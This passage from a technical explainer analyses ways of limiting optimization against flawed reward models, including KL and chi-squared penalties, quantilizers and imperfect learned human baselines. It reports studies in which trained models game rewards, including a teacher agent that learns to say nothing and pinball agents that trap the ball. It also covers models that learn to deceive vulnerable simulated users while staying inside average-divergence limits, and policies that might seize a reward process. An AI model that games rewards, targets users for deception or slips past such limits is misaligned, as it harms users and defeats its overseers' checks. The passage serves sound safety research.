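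When the errors have light tails and don't depend on true value, average true value instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. This can fail if the errors depend on true value, even when their tails are light. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge makes errors only on replies with true values between −1 and 1. Those errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre replies, so extreme selection can't raise average true value above 1, although much better replies exist.

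The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the score rules out this kind of failure. Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models, which seemed to have light tails. They also searched for texts that one of these models would greatly overrate. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

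If real errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related, as they are in the running example, where the deceptive reply does great harm even though no score exceeds 10. Capping scores can also create new errors. A trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

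### Penalizing rare actions more heavily

A different penalty can make rare actions more expensive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence, which is

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence depends on how many times more likely each action has become, whereas KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that number. If the deceptive reply initially has a probability of 1 in 1,000, making it certain produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

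Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee based on r, the correlation between score and true value in the base distribution. If r is positive, then

(gain in true value)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [(gain in score)/σ_score − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where each σ is a standard deviation in the base distribution. Whenever the expression in square brackets is positive, true value must have improved. The theorem suggests subtracting σ_score √(1 − r²) √χ² from the average score and maximizing the result.

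In the running example, r is 0.39, and this method produces a policy with a modeled approval of 5.8 and a true value of 5.4. The theorem guarantees about half of the improvement in true value. With a KL penalty, a policy with the same modeled approval has a true value of 4.9 and gives the deceptive reply about twice as often. The chi-squared penalty does better because it makes a reply's probability grow linearly with its score above a cutoff, while a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially.

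But a designer has to estimate r. A designer whose sample contained no deceptive replies would estimate it as 1, and the suggested penalty would be zero, so the system would maximize approval alone.

In the researchers' chatbot experiment, the choice between a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty made little difference. A larger reward model provided the true reward, which was 16.37 for the original chatbot. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The KL results varied between runs by more than the difference between the two penalties. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues reported results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer without access to the true reward couldn't identify.

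The choice of what the penalty compared mattered much more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent chose insulin doses using a reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the agent's actions, but over many steps it can push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing changes in how often the agent reached each situation and took each action there.

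| Training in the diabetes simulation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalizing actions alone prevented a disaster but brought no improvement. The two ways of applying the penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they differ once an agent's choices affect the situations it faces next.

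### Agents trained with simulated users

A human model can also play the person an agent talks to, and the agent may learn to exploit the model's behavior. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with customer-service agents that had to make the right changes to a database. The reward depended on the state of the database, so an agent gained nothing just by pleasing the simulated customer. But it could learn phrases that led this particular customer to give away extra hints.

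Two agents started from the same model and trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. The customer's wording varied little for one agent and a lot for the other. The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward during training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no such decline. The other agent's results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the agent trained with the predictable customer.

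Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to exploit its simulator, though they don't identify the phrases responsible, and no real customers took part. The results show that the agent's skills became too specific to one simulated customer. Both runs used the same training method, so the difference came from the human model rather than from a limit on optimization.

Exploitation can be more deliberate when the simulated user also provides the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

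Such targeting can be hard to detect with an average measure of optimization strength. Suppose a system always gives the deceptive reply to 2% of users and imitates the person for the rest. Its KL divergence is 6.9 nats for the targeted users but only 0.14 nats on average, so a designer who limited the average would see little change in the system.

Training with a human model can also help an agent work with real people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues studied a cooperative cooking game based on Overcooked. Agents trained with copies of themselves coordinated well with those copies but badly with a model that imitated human players. Agents trained with a human model did better, and the same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The human model was a partner rather than a judge, and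 the reward came from the meals the pair delivered. An agent could still adapt too closely to the model's habits, but it couldn't earn points by persuading its partner that a bad meal was good.

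## Quantilization, or sampling from the better part of human behavior

A limit on KL divergence restrains behavior only on average, so a rare and harmful action can still become much more common. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits the probability of each action separately. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from those actions in proportion to how often the person would take them.

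The fraction q refers to probability, not to the number of distinct actions. In the running example, the deceptive reply makes up 0.1% of the person's replies, however many ways there are to word it. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, the quantilizer keeps just enough of that probability to reach q.

When q is 1, the quantilizer keeps every action and so imitates the person exactly. As q approaches 0, it keeps only the highest-scoring action and becomes a maximizer limited to actions the person has some chance of taking.

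In the running example, a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of the person's replies. These are the deceptive replies (0.1%) and the excellent ones (9.9%). Dividing both by 0.1 gives a 1% chance of a deceptive reply and a 99% chance of an excellent one. The average true value is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−100), or about 6.9.

| q | Chance of deceptive reply | Modeled approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
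| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 8.2 | −2.8 |
| 0.001 (maximization) | 100% | 10 | −100 |

The best value of q here is 0.1, which beats the best results for best-of-n (5.9) and a KL penalty (4.9). Lowering q to 0.01 adds only 0.2 points of modeled approval, because nearly all the replies were already excellent, but it makes the deceptive reply ten times as common.

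### The bound on hidden cost

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action above the cutoff has Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action below it has Q(a) = 0, and an action at the cutoff falls somewhere between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning its modeled approval minus its true value, and suppose that this is never negative. Then

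E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of imitating the person. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. In the running example, the person's average hidden cost is 0.001 × 110 = 0.11 points. The 0.1-quantilizer's is 1.1 points, the most the bound allows, because the only overrated reply has the top score.

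The proof assumes only that the average hidden harm from the person's actions is below some limit. It doesn't assume anything about which actions the approval model overrates, or why.

Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee on these terms. Suppose the designer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k over the base distribution D. For any strategy, let a be the action whose probability most exceeds the person's, measured as a ratio, and let t be that ratio. In the worst case, a is the only action with a hidden cost. That cost is then k/D(a), so the expected cost is k for the person and tk for the strategy. A designer who wants to limit the worst case must therefore limit t.

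If no action's probability can exceed t times its base probability, the highest average score comes from working down from the best action, giving each one t times its base probability until the total reaches 1. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

Best-of-10 sampling also can't make any reply more than ten times as likely, but its modeled approval is 7.0 instead of 8.0 because 35% of the time, none of its ten draws comes from the top tenth.

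Discarding the highest-scoring replies as well works only if the exploit is among them. In the example, the deceptive reply has the highest score, so an agent that skipped the top 1% of replies and sampled from the next 10% would never deceive anyone, and the true value of its replies would average 7.7. If the deceptive reply instead scored 7.9, just below the excellent ones, the same agent would give it 1% of the time. It would also replace some excellent replies with ordinary ones, and its average would be 6.6, compared with 6.9 for the usual quantilizer. Taylor's guarantee covers both cases because it doesn't depend on where the exploits are. A designer with good reason to think that errors grow with the score could do better by cutting off the top.

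### A cap on every action compared with a limit on the average

The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An optimizer with a KL penalty that reaches the same divergence gives the deceptive reply 16% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer, and its replies have an average true value of about −9.

The gap widens for rarer actions. With a KL limit of 2.3 nats, a policy can take a one-in-a-million action about 20% of the time if it otherwise behaves like the person. A 0.1-quantilizer can take that action at most once in 100,000 times. Any policy that makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the person does also has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q), but a limit on KL divergence doesn't imply any such cap.

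Quantilization also protects against the heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty fail completely, because a quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the person's, however extreme the individual errors are.

### How small q should be

If the designer knows k, the best q is the one that maximizes the guaranteed true value, which is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. In the running example, the answer changes in jumps:

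| Assumed average hidden cost k | Best q | What the quantilizer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | 0.001 | Always gives the top-scoring reply |
| 0.002 to 0.3 | 0.1 | Gives excellent and deceptive replies |
| 0.3 to 2.4 | 0.7 | Discards only the careless replies |
| Above 2.4 | 1 | Imitates the person |

The actual value of k is 0.11, so the right choice of q is 0.1. Designers can use this calculation to choose q if they can put a limit on k, which answers the common criticism that quantilizers require them to set q by hand. But a designer who estimates k from a small sample of replies will probably miss the deceptive one and conclude that maximization is best.

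Another version of the idea sets a minimum score instead of a fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can see its reward in each state, although some states inflate the reading. In the paper's example, a robot's reward signal is too high in the shower. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among those with a reading above the threshold and stays there. Suppose 200 of the states above the threshold are truly good and 10 only look good. A maximizer goes to the state with the highest reading, which may well be one of the 10, while the quantilizing agent picks a bad one less than 5% of the time. This protection depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones above the threshold.

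### Why the base distribution matters

The guarantee compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it gives little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. A railroad example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate this. An agent controls two switches at a junction with two trains. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, which makes them crash. The agent's learned values are correct except that it values the crash at 1.

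Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a single error like this can be enough for unlimited optimization to produce the worst outcome. They present the result as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers, rather than rely on training alone.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 starts from a base distribution in which all four settings are equally likely. The top half consists of the crash and the setting where both trains go straight, so the trains crash half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under random switching. Now suppose the base distribution comes from a signal operator who lets both trains go straight 90% of the time and causes a crash once in 10,000 times. The same quantilizer causes a crash twice in 10,000 times and otherwise lets both trains go straight.

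A uniform base distribution also removes the protection against seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers with such a base, among other decision rules. If most available outcomes require the agent to stay in control, then most outcomes in the top fraction will too, under most scoring rules. People rarely respond to an ordinary task by seizing control, so such actions are rare in a human base distribution.

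MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer an objection to agents that settle for a good enough result. The objection is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer's results are certainly good enough. A person would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer that samples from human behavior would hardly ever do it either.

### Many decisions in a row

The cap applies to whatever the agent samples. If it makes T decisions and quantilizes each one separately, each choice can become up to 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of T choices can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely.

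Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the person has a 10% chance of taking each step after completing the ones before it. The person would complete the plan once in 10 billion attempts. But if each step is exactly the top-scoring tenth of the options at that point, a 0.1-quantilizer that decides one step at a time will complete the plan every time. An agent that instead samples whole plans from the top tenth will complete it at most once in a billion attempts.

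This problem arises even within a single reply, because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Quantilizing each of 200 words with q = 0.5 could make a particular reply about 10⁶⁰ times as likely, while quantilizing finished replies could at most double its probability.

Quantilizing whole plans is safer than quantilizing each decision separately, but it loses much of the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 100 unrelated decisions, and the score of each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With q = 0.1, quantilizing each decision separately raises the total score by about 175 points on average. Choosing from the top tenth of whole plans raises it by only about 17.5, because even a good plan contains many mediocre choices.

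Quantilizing each decision separately is reasonable when each decision's harm depends on that decision alone. The expected harm from each decision, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times what the person would cause. For example, if an agent sends unrelated replies to many users and the person would deceive one user in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer would deceive at most one in 100 on average. The rapid growth in risk comes from harms that several steps cause together, such as blocking a camera and then cheating unseen.

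For tasks where hidden costs depend on the situations an agent reaches, a middle course is to limit how much more often the agent may reach any situation than the person does, rather than capping the probability of each plan. Standard methods can efficiently find the best policy under this limit when the environment is finite and fully known. Like the penalty that worked best in the diabetes simulation, this approach accounts for where an agent's choices lead as well as the choices themselves.

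### When imitation or maximization has the better guarantee

Taylor's guarantee assumes that an action is never better than its score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes what happens without this assumption, defining true value as the score plus a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. All the designer knows about the hidden reward is that it averages at least −k over a set of human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something important out of the scoring rule will still show it in the demonstrations.

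| Possible hidden reward of an action | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilization |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Imitation or maximization, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitation |

Even in the case that favors quantilization, hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If an action can be up to b points better than its score, the quantilizer's worst expected loss rises from k/q to k/q + b(1 − q)/q. This is because small hidden benefits in common actions can offset a large hidden loss in a rare one, so the demonstrations look fine on average. With k = 0.11 and q = 0.1, hidden benefits of up to 1 point raise the worst expected loss from 1.1 points to 10.1.

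When hidden losses have a limit, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest score minus that limit. In the running example, if no reply could be more than 2 points worse than its score, maximization would guarantee 8 points and imitation 4.3. If the limit were 110, maximization would guarantee −100 and imitation would still guarantee 4.3. A quantilizer has no advantage over maximization here, because all the hidden benefits might belong to actions it discards. Every action it keeps could then have the largest possible loss, and those actions would score lower on average than the maximizer's choice.

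If hidden rewards have no limit, only exact imitation is safe. Under any other strategy, the agent takes some actions more often than the person would and others less often. An action it takes more often might carry an enormous hidden loss, and one it takes less often an enormous hidden benefit, so that the two cancel out for the person but not for the agent.

An open-ended task with effects far into the future seems closest to this last case, since an unusual action might turn out far better or far worse than expected. Quantilization suits narrower tasks better, because an unusual action in them is much more likely to have a hidden harm than a hidden benefit.

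Carey also warns about methods that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior. If such a method picks a single action that the person almost never takes, its loss can be arbitrarily large. A quantilizer avoids this because it still chooses at random.

### A test with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, giving the agents a flawed scoring rule and judging them by what a designer would want. In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish quickly, but the rule rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should stay up and move forward, but the rule rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the rule is the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. The designer wants a high score without this trick.

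The demonstrations came from people playing the games. Carey ranked whole games by the flawed rule and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q, for several values of q down to 0.01. Carey compared this with a network that imitated all the games and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed rule.

| Task | Human games | Quantilizers compared with maximization | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
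|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Better | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Better | Somewhat worse |

The maximizers all exploited the flaw. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers avoided the worst of these failures, but so did imitation, which was simpler. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

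The results also don't match the theory. Video Pinball was the only task where quantilization had a guarantee, because the hidden penalty for trapping the ball could never be positive. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where the games with the most forward lean also tended to be good, so imitating them helped.

Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks learned from a limited sample and copied it imperfectly. This problem could be serious, because the top 1% contains only about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little for training a network to play from the screen. So the tests support quantilization over maximizing a bad rule, but give only weak evidence that quantilization improves on imitation.

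### Does a quantilizer have enough choice to be useful?

Choosing from the top fraction q takes about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for one in a million. One objection is that a perfect optimizer that can output only slightly more bits than this could do as well as the quantilizer. A list of randomly generated strategies a few times 1/q long is almost certain to contain one from the top fraction q, and the optimizer can give its position in log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and had found this unsatisfactory, so according to this objection, quantilizers are no better.

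The two agents can reach similar scores, but the risk depends on which strategies are on the list. If they are short computer programs, a few dozen bits may be enough to specify something no person would do. If they are samples of human behavior, picking the best of the first n is best-of-n sampling, which also caps how much more likely any action can become. The argument is therefore good against quantilizing over arbitrary programs but much weaker against quantilizing over human behavior.

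Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, objects that quantilizers become more capable only by becoming more dangerous. Jermyn assumes that designers would get the base distribution by asking a language model trained on human text to describe how a good person would do the task. A single sampled plan is about as safe and capable as that person's own. Taking the best of many samples yields more capable plans that were unlikely under the original distribution, but it also makes harmful plans more likely in the same way.

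Danger and power rise together, but not always at the same rate. In the running example, moving from imitation to q = 0.1 makes both excellent and deceptive replies ten times as common, and the average true value still rises from 4.3 to 6.9. This works because the person already writes excellent replies almost 10% of the time. If a task needs an idea a person would have once in a trillion attempts, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the bound allows a trillion times the person's hidden cost. Quantilization is thus most useful for reliably matching people's better work, and Jermyn's objection is strongest for tasks well beyond human ability.

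Taylor proposed a "targeted-impact" version that might improve the trade-off by requiring low impact only in a restricted domain. Jermyn could not see how it differed from the ordinary algorithm.

A reader replied that quantilizers were meant only as a safer alternative to other kinds of AI when good actions don't require heavy selection, not as a way to make a model of human behavior safer. This reader thought the more important danger was that the model's behavior might not be safe to begin with. Another reader objected that the guarantee fails if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits might not exist. Taylor's theorem needs a limit only on the average harm over human behavior, but a rare disaster can make even that average large. If people take some action once in a billion times and it does a trillion points of harm, it adds 1,000 points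 to the average, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 10,000.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers because it expects them to perform significantly worse, with too little benefit to justify the loss. They restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where the score is reliable. If the top-scoring reply in the running example really were worth 10 points, a maximizer would get 10 and a 0.1-quantilizer only 8.

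Whether that loss is too great depends on how bad the exploits are. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that maximizes a flawed reward based on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while random behavior is harmless, as when an untrained robot falls over. They prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and leaves the agent useful. This shows that a limit on optimization need not remove all the benefit, although the result doesn't concern quantilizers and a designer still has to find the right amount.

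### Building one

Recent work discusses quantilizers more often than it builds them. *Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

For moderate values of q, a language model can be quantilized without special training. The designer samples many replies, finds the cutoff score for the top fraction q, then keeps sampling until a reply exceeds it. This takes about 1/q samples per reply, or ten for a 0.1-quantilizer. When q is one in a million, it takes a million samples to gain 20 bits of selection, and Jermyn doubts that this can compete with using a larger model.

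A better selection method can't always avoid the need for many samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compares selection methods with a policy that makes a good reply C times as likely as the original model does. It constructs cases in which every method that chooses from fewer than C/2 samples does worse than that policy. The gap grows with C and with the judge's error, up to a fixed limit.

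A designer could do the sampling only once, by collecting high-scoring replies and training a second model to imitate them. This is roughly what Carey did with the games. The second model responds quickly, but the 1/q guarantee no longer strictly applies to it, because it might learn to take some actions more often than they appear in the collected replies.

For very small q, training would have to search for good actions directly. One suggestion resembles Christiano's game, in which a judge guesses whether an action came from Hugh or Arthur. Here the judge would instead bet at odds set by q, so that it could profit only from actions that the agent takes more than 1/q times as often as the person. Training the agent so that the judge cannot profit would enforce the cap without a million samples per action. But the agent would again be optimizing against a learned judge, and the cap would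 hold only for differences the judge could detect.

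## When the human baseline is itself a learned guess

A quantilizer's bound limits its hidden cost relative to that of the base distribution. The calculations so far used the person's actual behavior as the base distribution, but a real system has only a prediction of that behavior.

Suppose a predictor has learned the person's habits well but is unsure how often the person deceives. It gives the deceptive reply a probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, and ordinary replies 59.1% instead of 60%. The top tenth of its distribution is then one part deceptive replies to nine parts excellent ones, so a 0.1-quantilizer gives the deceptive reply 10% of the time. The average true value falls from 6.9 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2.8, while modeled approval rises slightly, from 8.0 to 8.2. Other methods suffer too:

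| Method | True value with the real distribution | True value with the predicted one |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 4.9 | −4.5 |
| Best of 10 | 5.9 | −3.3 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 6.9 | −2.8 |

Imitation loses least because sampling does not magnify the error. A designer who knew about the error could weaken the quantilizer, but even the best choice, q = 0.7, has a true value of 3.9, which is lower than that of perfect imitation.

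If a predictor overstates an action's probability by a factor of c, a quantilizer can take that action up to c/q times as often as the person would. If the person would never take the action, the person's behavior sets no limit.

Ordinary training does little to correct such an error. An imitator's average training penalty is only 0.007 nats higher with the wrong frequencies than with the correct ones. On deceptive replies, the imitator with the wrong frequencies has a lower penalty because it assigns them a higher probability. A sample of 440 replies would on average favor the correct frequencies by only about 20 to 1.

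Developers of language models also work from a learned baseline. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), they commonly limit the trained model's KL divergence from a fixed reference, typically the model they started with. Some methods instead update the reference during training, setting it to the current policy or a running average of recent policies. Many small changes can then add up to a large departure from the original model and from the people it learned to imitate.

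### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimizer could exploit this gap. Their argument begins with the fact that KL divergence, unlike distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With distance, if one town is a mile from a second, and the second is a mile from a third, the first and third are at most two miles apart.

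Suppose a person never presses a certain button, an imitator presses it once in 1,000 times, and an optimized system copies the imitator exactly. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, and the system's is zero. But the system's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the system sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

Training an imitator reduces the person's divergence from the imitator. This divergence is averaged over the actions the person takes, so the imitator can do very well in training while giving too much probability to actions that people never take. A safety limit should restrict the divergence in the other direction, from the system to the person, which is averaged over the actions the system takes.

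### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which uses many hypotheses about how the person behaves and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Each hypothesis's weight depends on its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted the person so far. In a new situation, hypotheses that have always made the same predictions may make different ones, and the imitator has no data to choose between them. It should then give some probability to strange behavior, which it can't rule out.

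Sampling from the imitator would rarely produce that behavior, so this argument is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's case for pure imitation. But an optimizer can find the behavior if it earns a high reward, and doing so may increase the KL divergence only slightly.

For example, suppose an imitator assigns a 0.1% probability to the hypothesis that the person would stay silent throughout a new kind of conversation, and all its other hypotheses rule out silence. An optimizer that makes the first silence certain incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. After that silence, the imitator assigns the silent hypothesis a probability of 100%, so the next 99 silences add no penalty. If the imitator had instead given each silence a separate 0.1% chance, the penalty for a hundred silences would have been 691 nats.

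Simple behaviors are the hardest to rule out. The imitator in the theory treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^-n. A complicated pattern of strange actions needs a long program, so it starts with very little weight. "Say nothing" needs only a short program, and so does "find the actions that earn the most reward", even if the actions themselves are complicated.

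### The main theorem

To prove their main theorem, Cohen and colleagues modify every hypothesis about the person in the same way. Each modified hypothesis matches the original's predictions until some event E first happens, and then predicts that the person will pursue nearly the maximum possible reward.

Suppose this change adds Δ bits to a program. The modified version then starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Data from before E can't change this ratio, because both versions predict it identically. When E happens, the modified versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits.

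According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying within Δ bits of the imitator for the rest of the agent's existence. Δ depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the event and the target level of reward, plus a constant for the search procedure. The proof multiplies the target by the probability of the history so far, and aiming slightly below the maximum can make this product easier to describe. If Δ were 30 bits, a total budget of about 21 nats would be enough. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the person behaves or how long the agent runs.

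The agent can keep its budget for later. It can imitate the person until something simple and new happens, then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. This is dangerous if such policies are harmful, for example because they involve taking control of the reward process.

The theorem relies on strong idealizations. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and can't be run exactly on any real computer. The optimizer has unlimited time to search. Nobody can calculate Δ for a real language model, so the theorem doesn't give developers a safe budget. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. If a problem remains even with such reasoning, better predictors won't necessarily remove it.

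### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of data about the person doesn't appear in the bound, so more data helps only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that could serve as E.

New simple events never run out. For example, the number of steps will always reach another power of two. After a million steps, the next power is 2²⁰, and writing the exponent, 20, takes about 5 bits. After a trillion steps, the next is 2⁴⁰, and writing the exponent takes about 6 bits, so a million times as much data adds only about one bit to the event's description.

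Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets. The proof doesn't establish how soon a simple new event will happen, and a real network might not predict that people will change their behavior at a power of two. But a widely used system will meet many new situations of more ordinary kinds.

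A KL limit can also fail to constrain a model in new situations because developers measure it only on their training prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that if the average KL divergence on a set of prompts is at most κ nats, the rate of unsafe replies on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2). A limit of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most ten percentage points. This guarantee doesn't cover plain chat if developers measured the divergence in a different context during training. Some large changes to a model also barely affect its KL divergence on the training prompts.

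Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which restricts how much probability can move between actions, fails even when the baseline is the real person. In the running example, a system allowed to move 10% of its probability would shift that 10% from careless replies to the deceptive one, lowering the true value to about −5.9. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the baseline gives zero probability.

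### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base distribution. A separate classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

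The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty on each token. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a limit into the network, giving the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They did three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

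With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student began to reply with silence. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and because silent turns are short, more of them fit into a conversation. Twenty silent exchanges would earn 10 points, for example, compared with at most 5 for five warm ones. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or force the student into silence every time, but it used almost all 10 moving in that direction.

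Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, as in the earlier example of the silent person. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the budget, the share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The longer conversations had a lower KL divergence per token, so a designer who watched only that figure would have thought the limit was tighter. The researchers therefore recommend that developers consider the total KL divergence.

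GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Teachers compared | Judge called the less optimized one better | Judge called it more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Unoptimized and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The experiment supports the claims that an imitator leaves some probability for a simple, strange behavior and that an optimizer can make that behavior common with little KL divergence from the imitator, though the result here was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple in general. Silence was probably close to the best policy here, but it would be simple whatever reward it earned. The experiment also didn't test whether an unprecedented event would trigger a switch, or how the safe budget changes with more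 training data.

It is also unclear how much of the problem came from using a learned baseline. A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior certain only if the baseline gives it a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. If real teachers fell silent that often, the same budget would have allowed this behavior even with a perfect model of them. Counting silent teachers in real transcripts would help answer this.

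In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The reader suggested checking whether a conversation looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary such as "the teacher never answers" might look much stranger than any one empty reply. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

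### An imitator that asks for help

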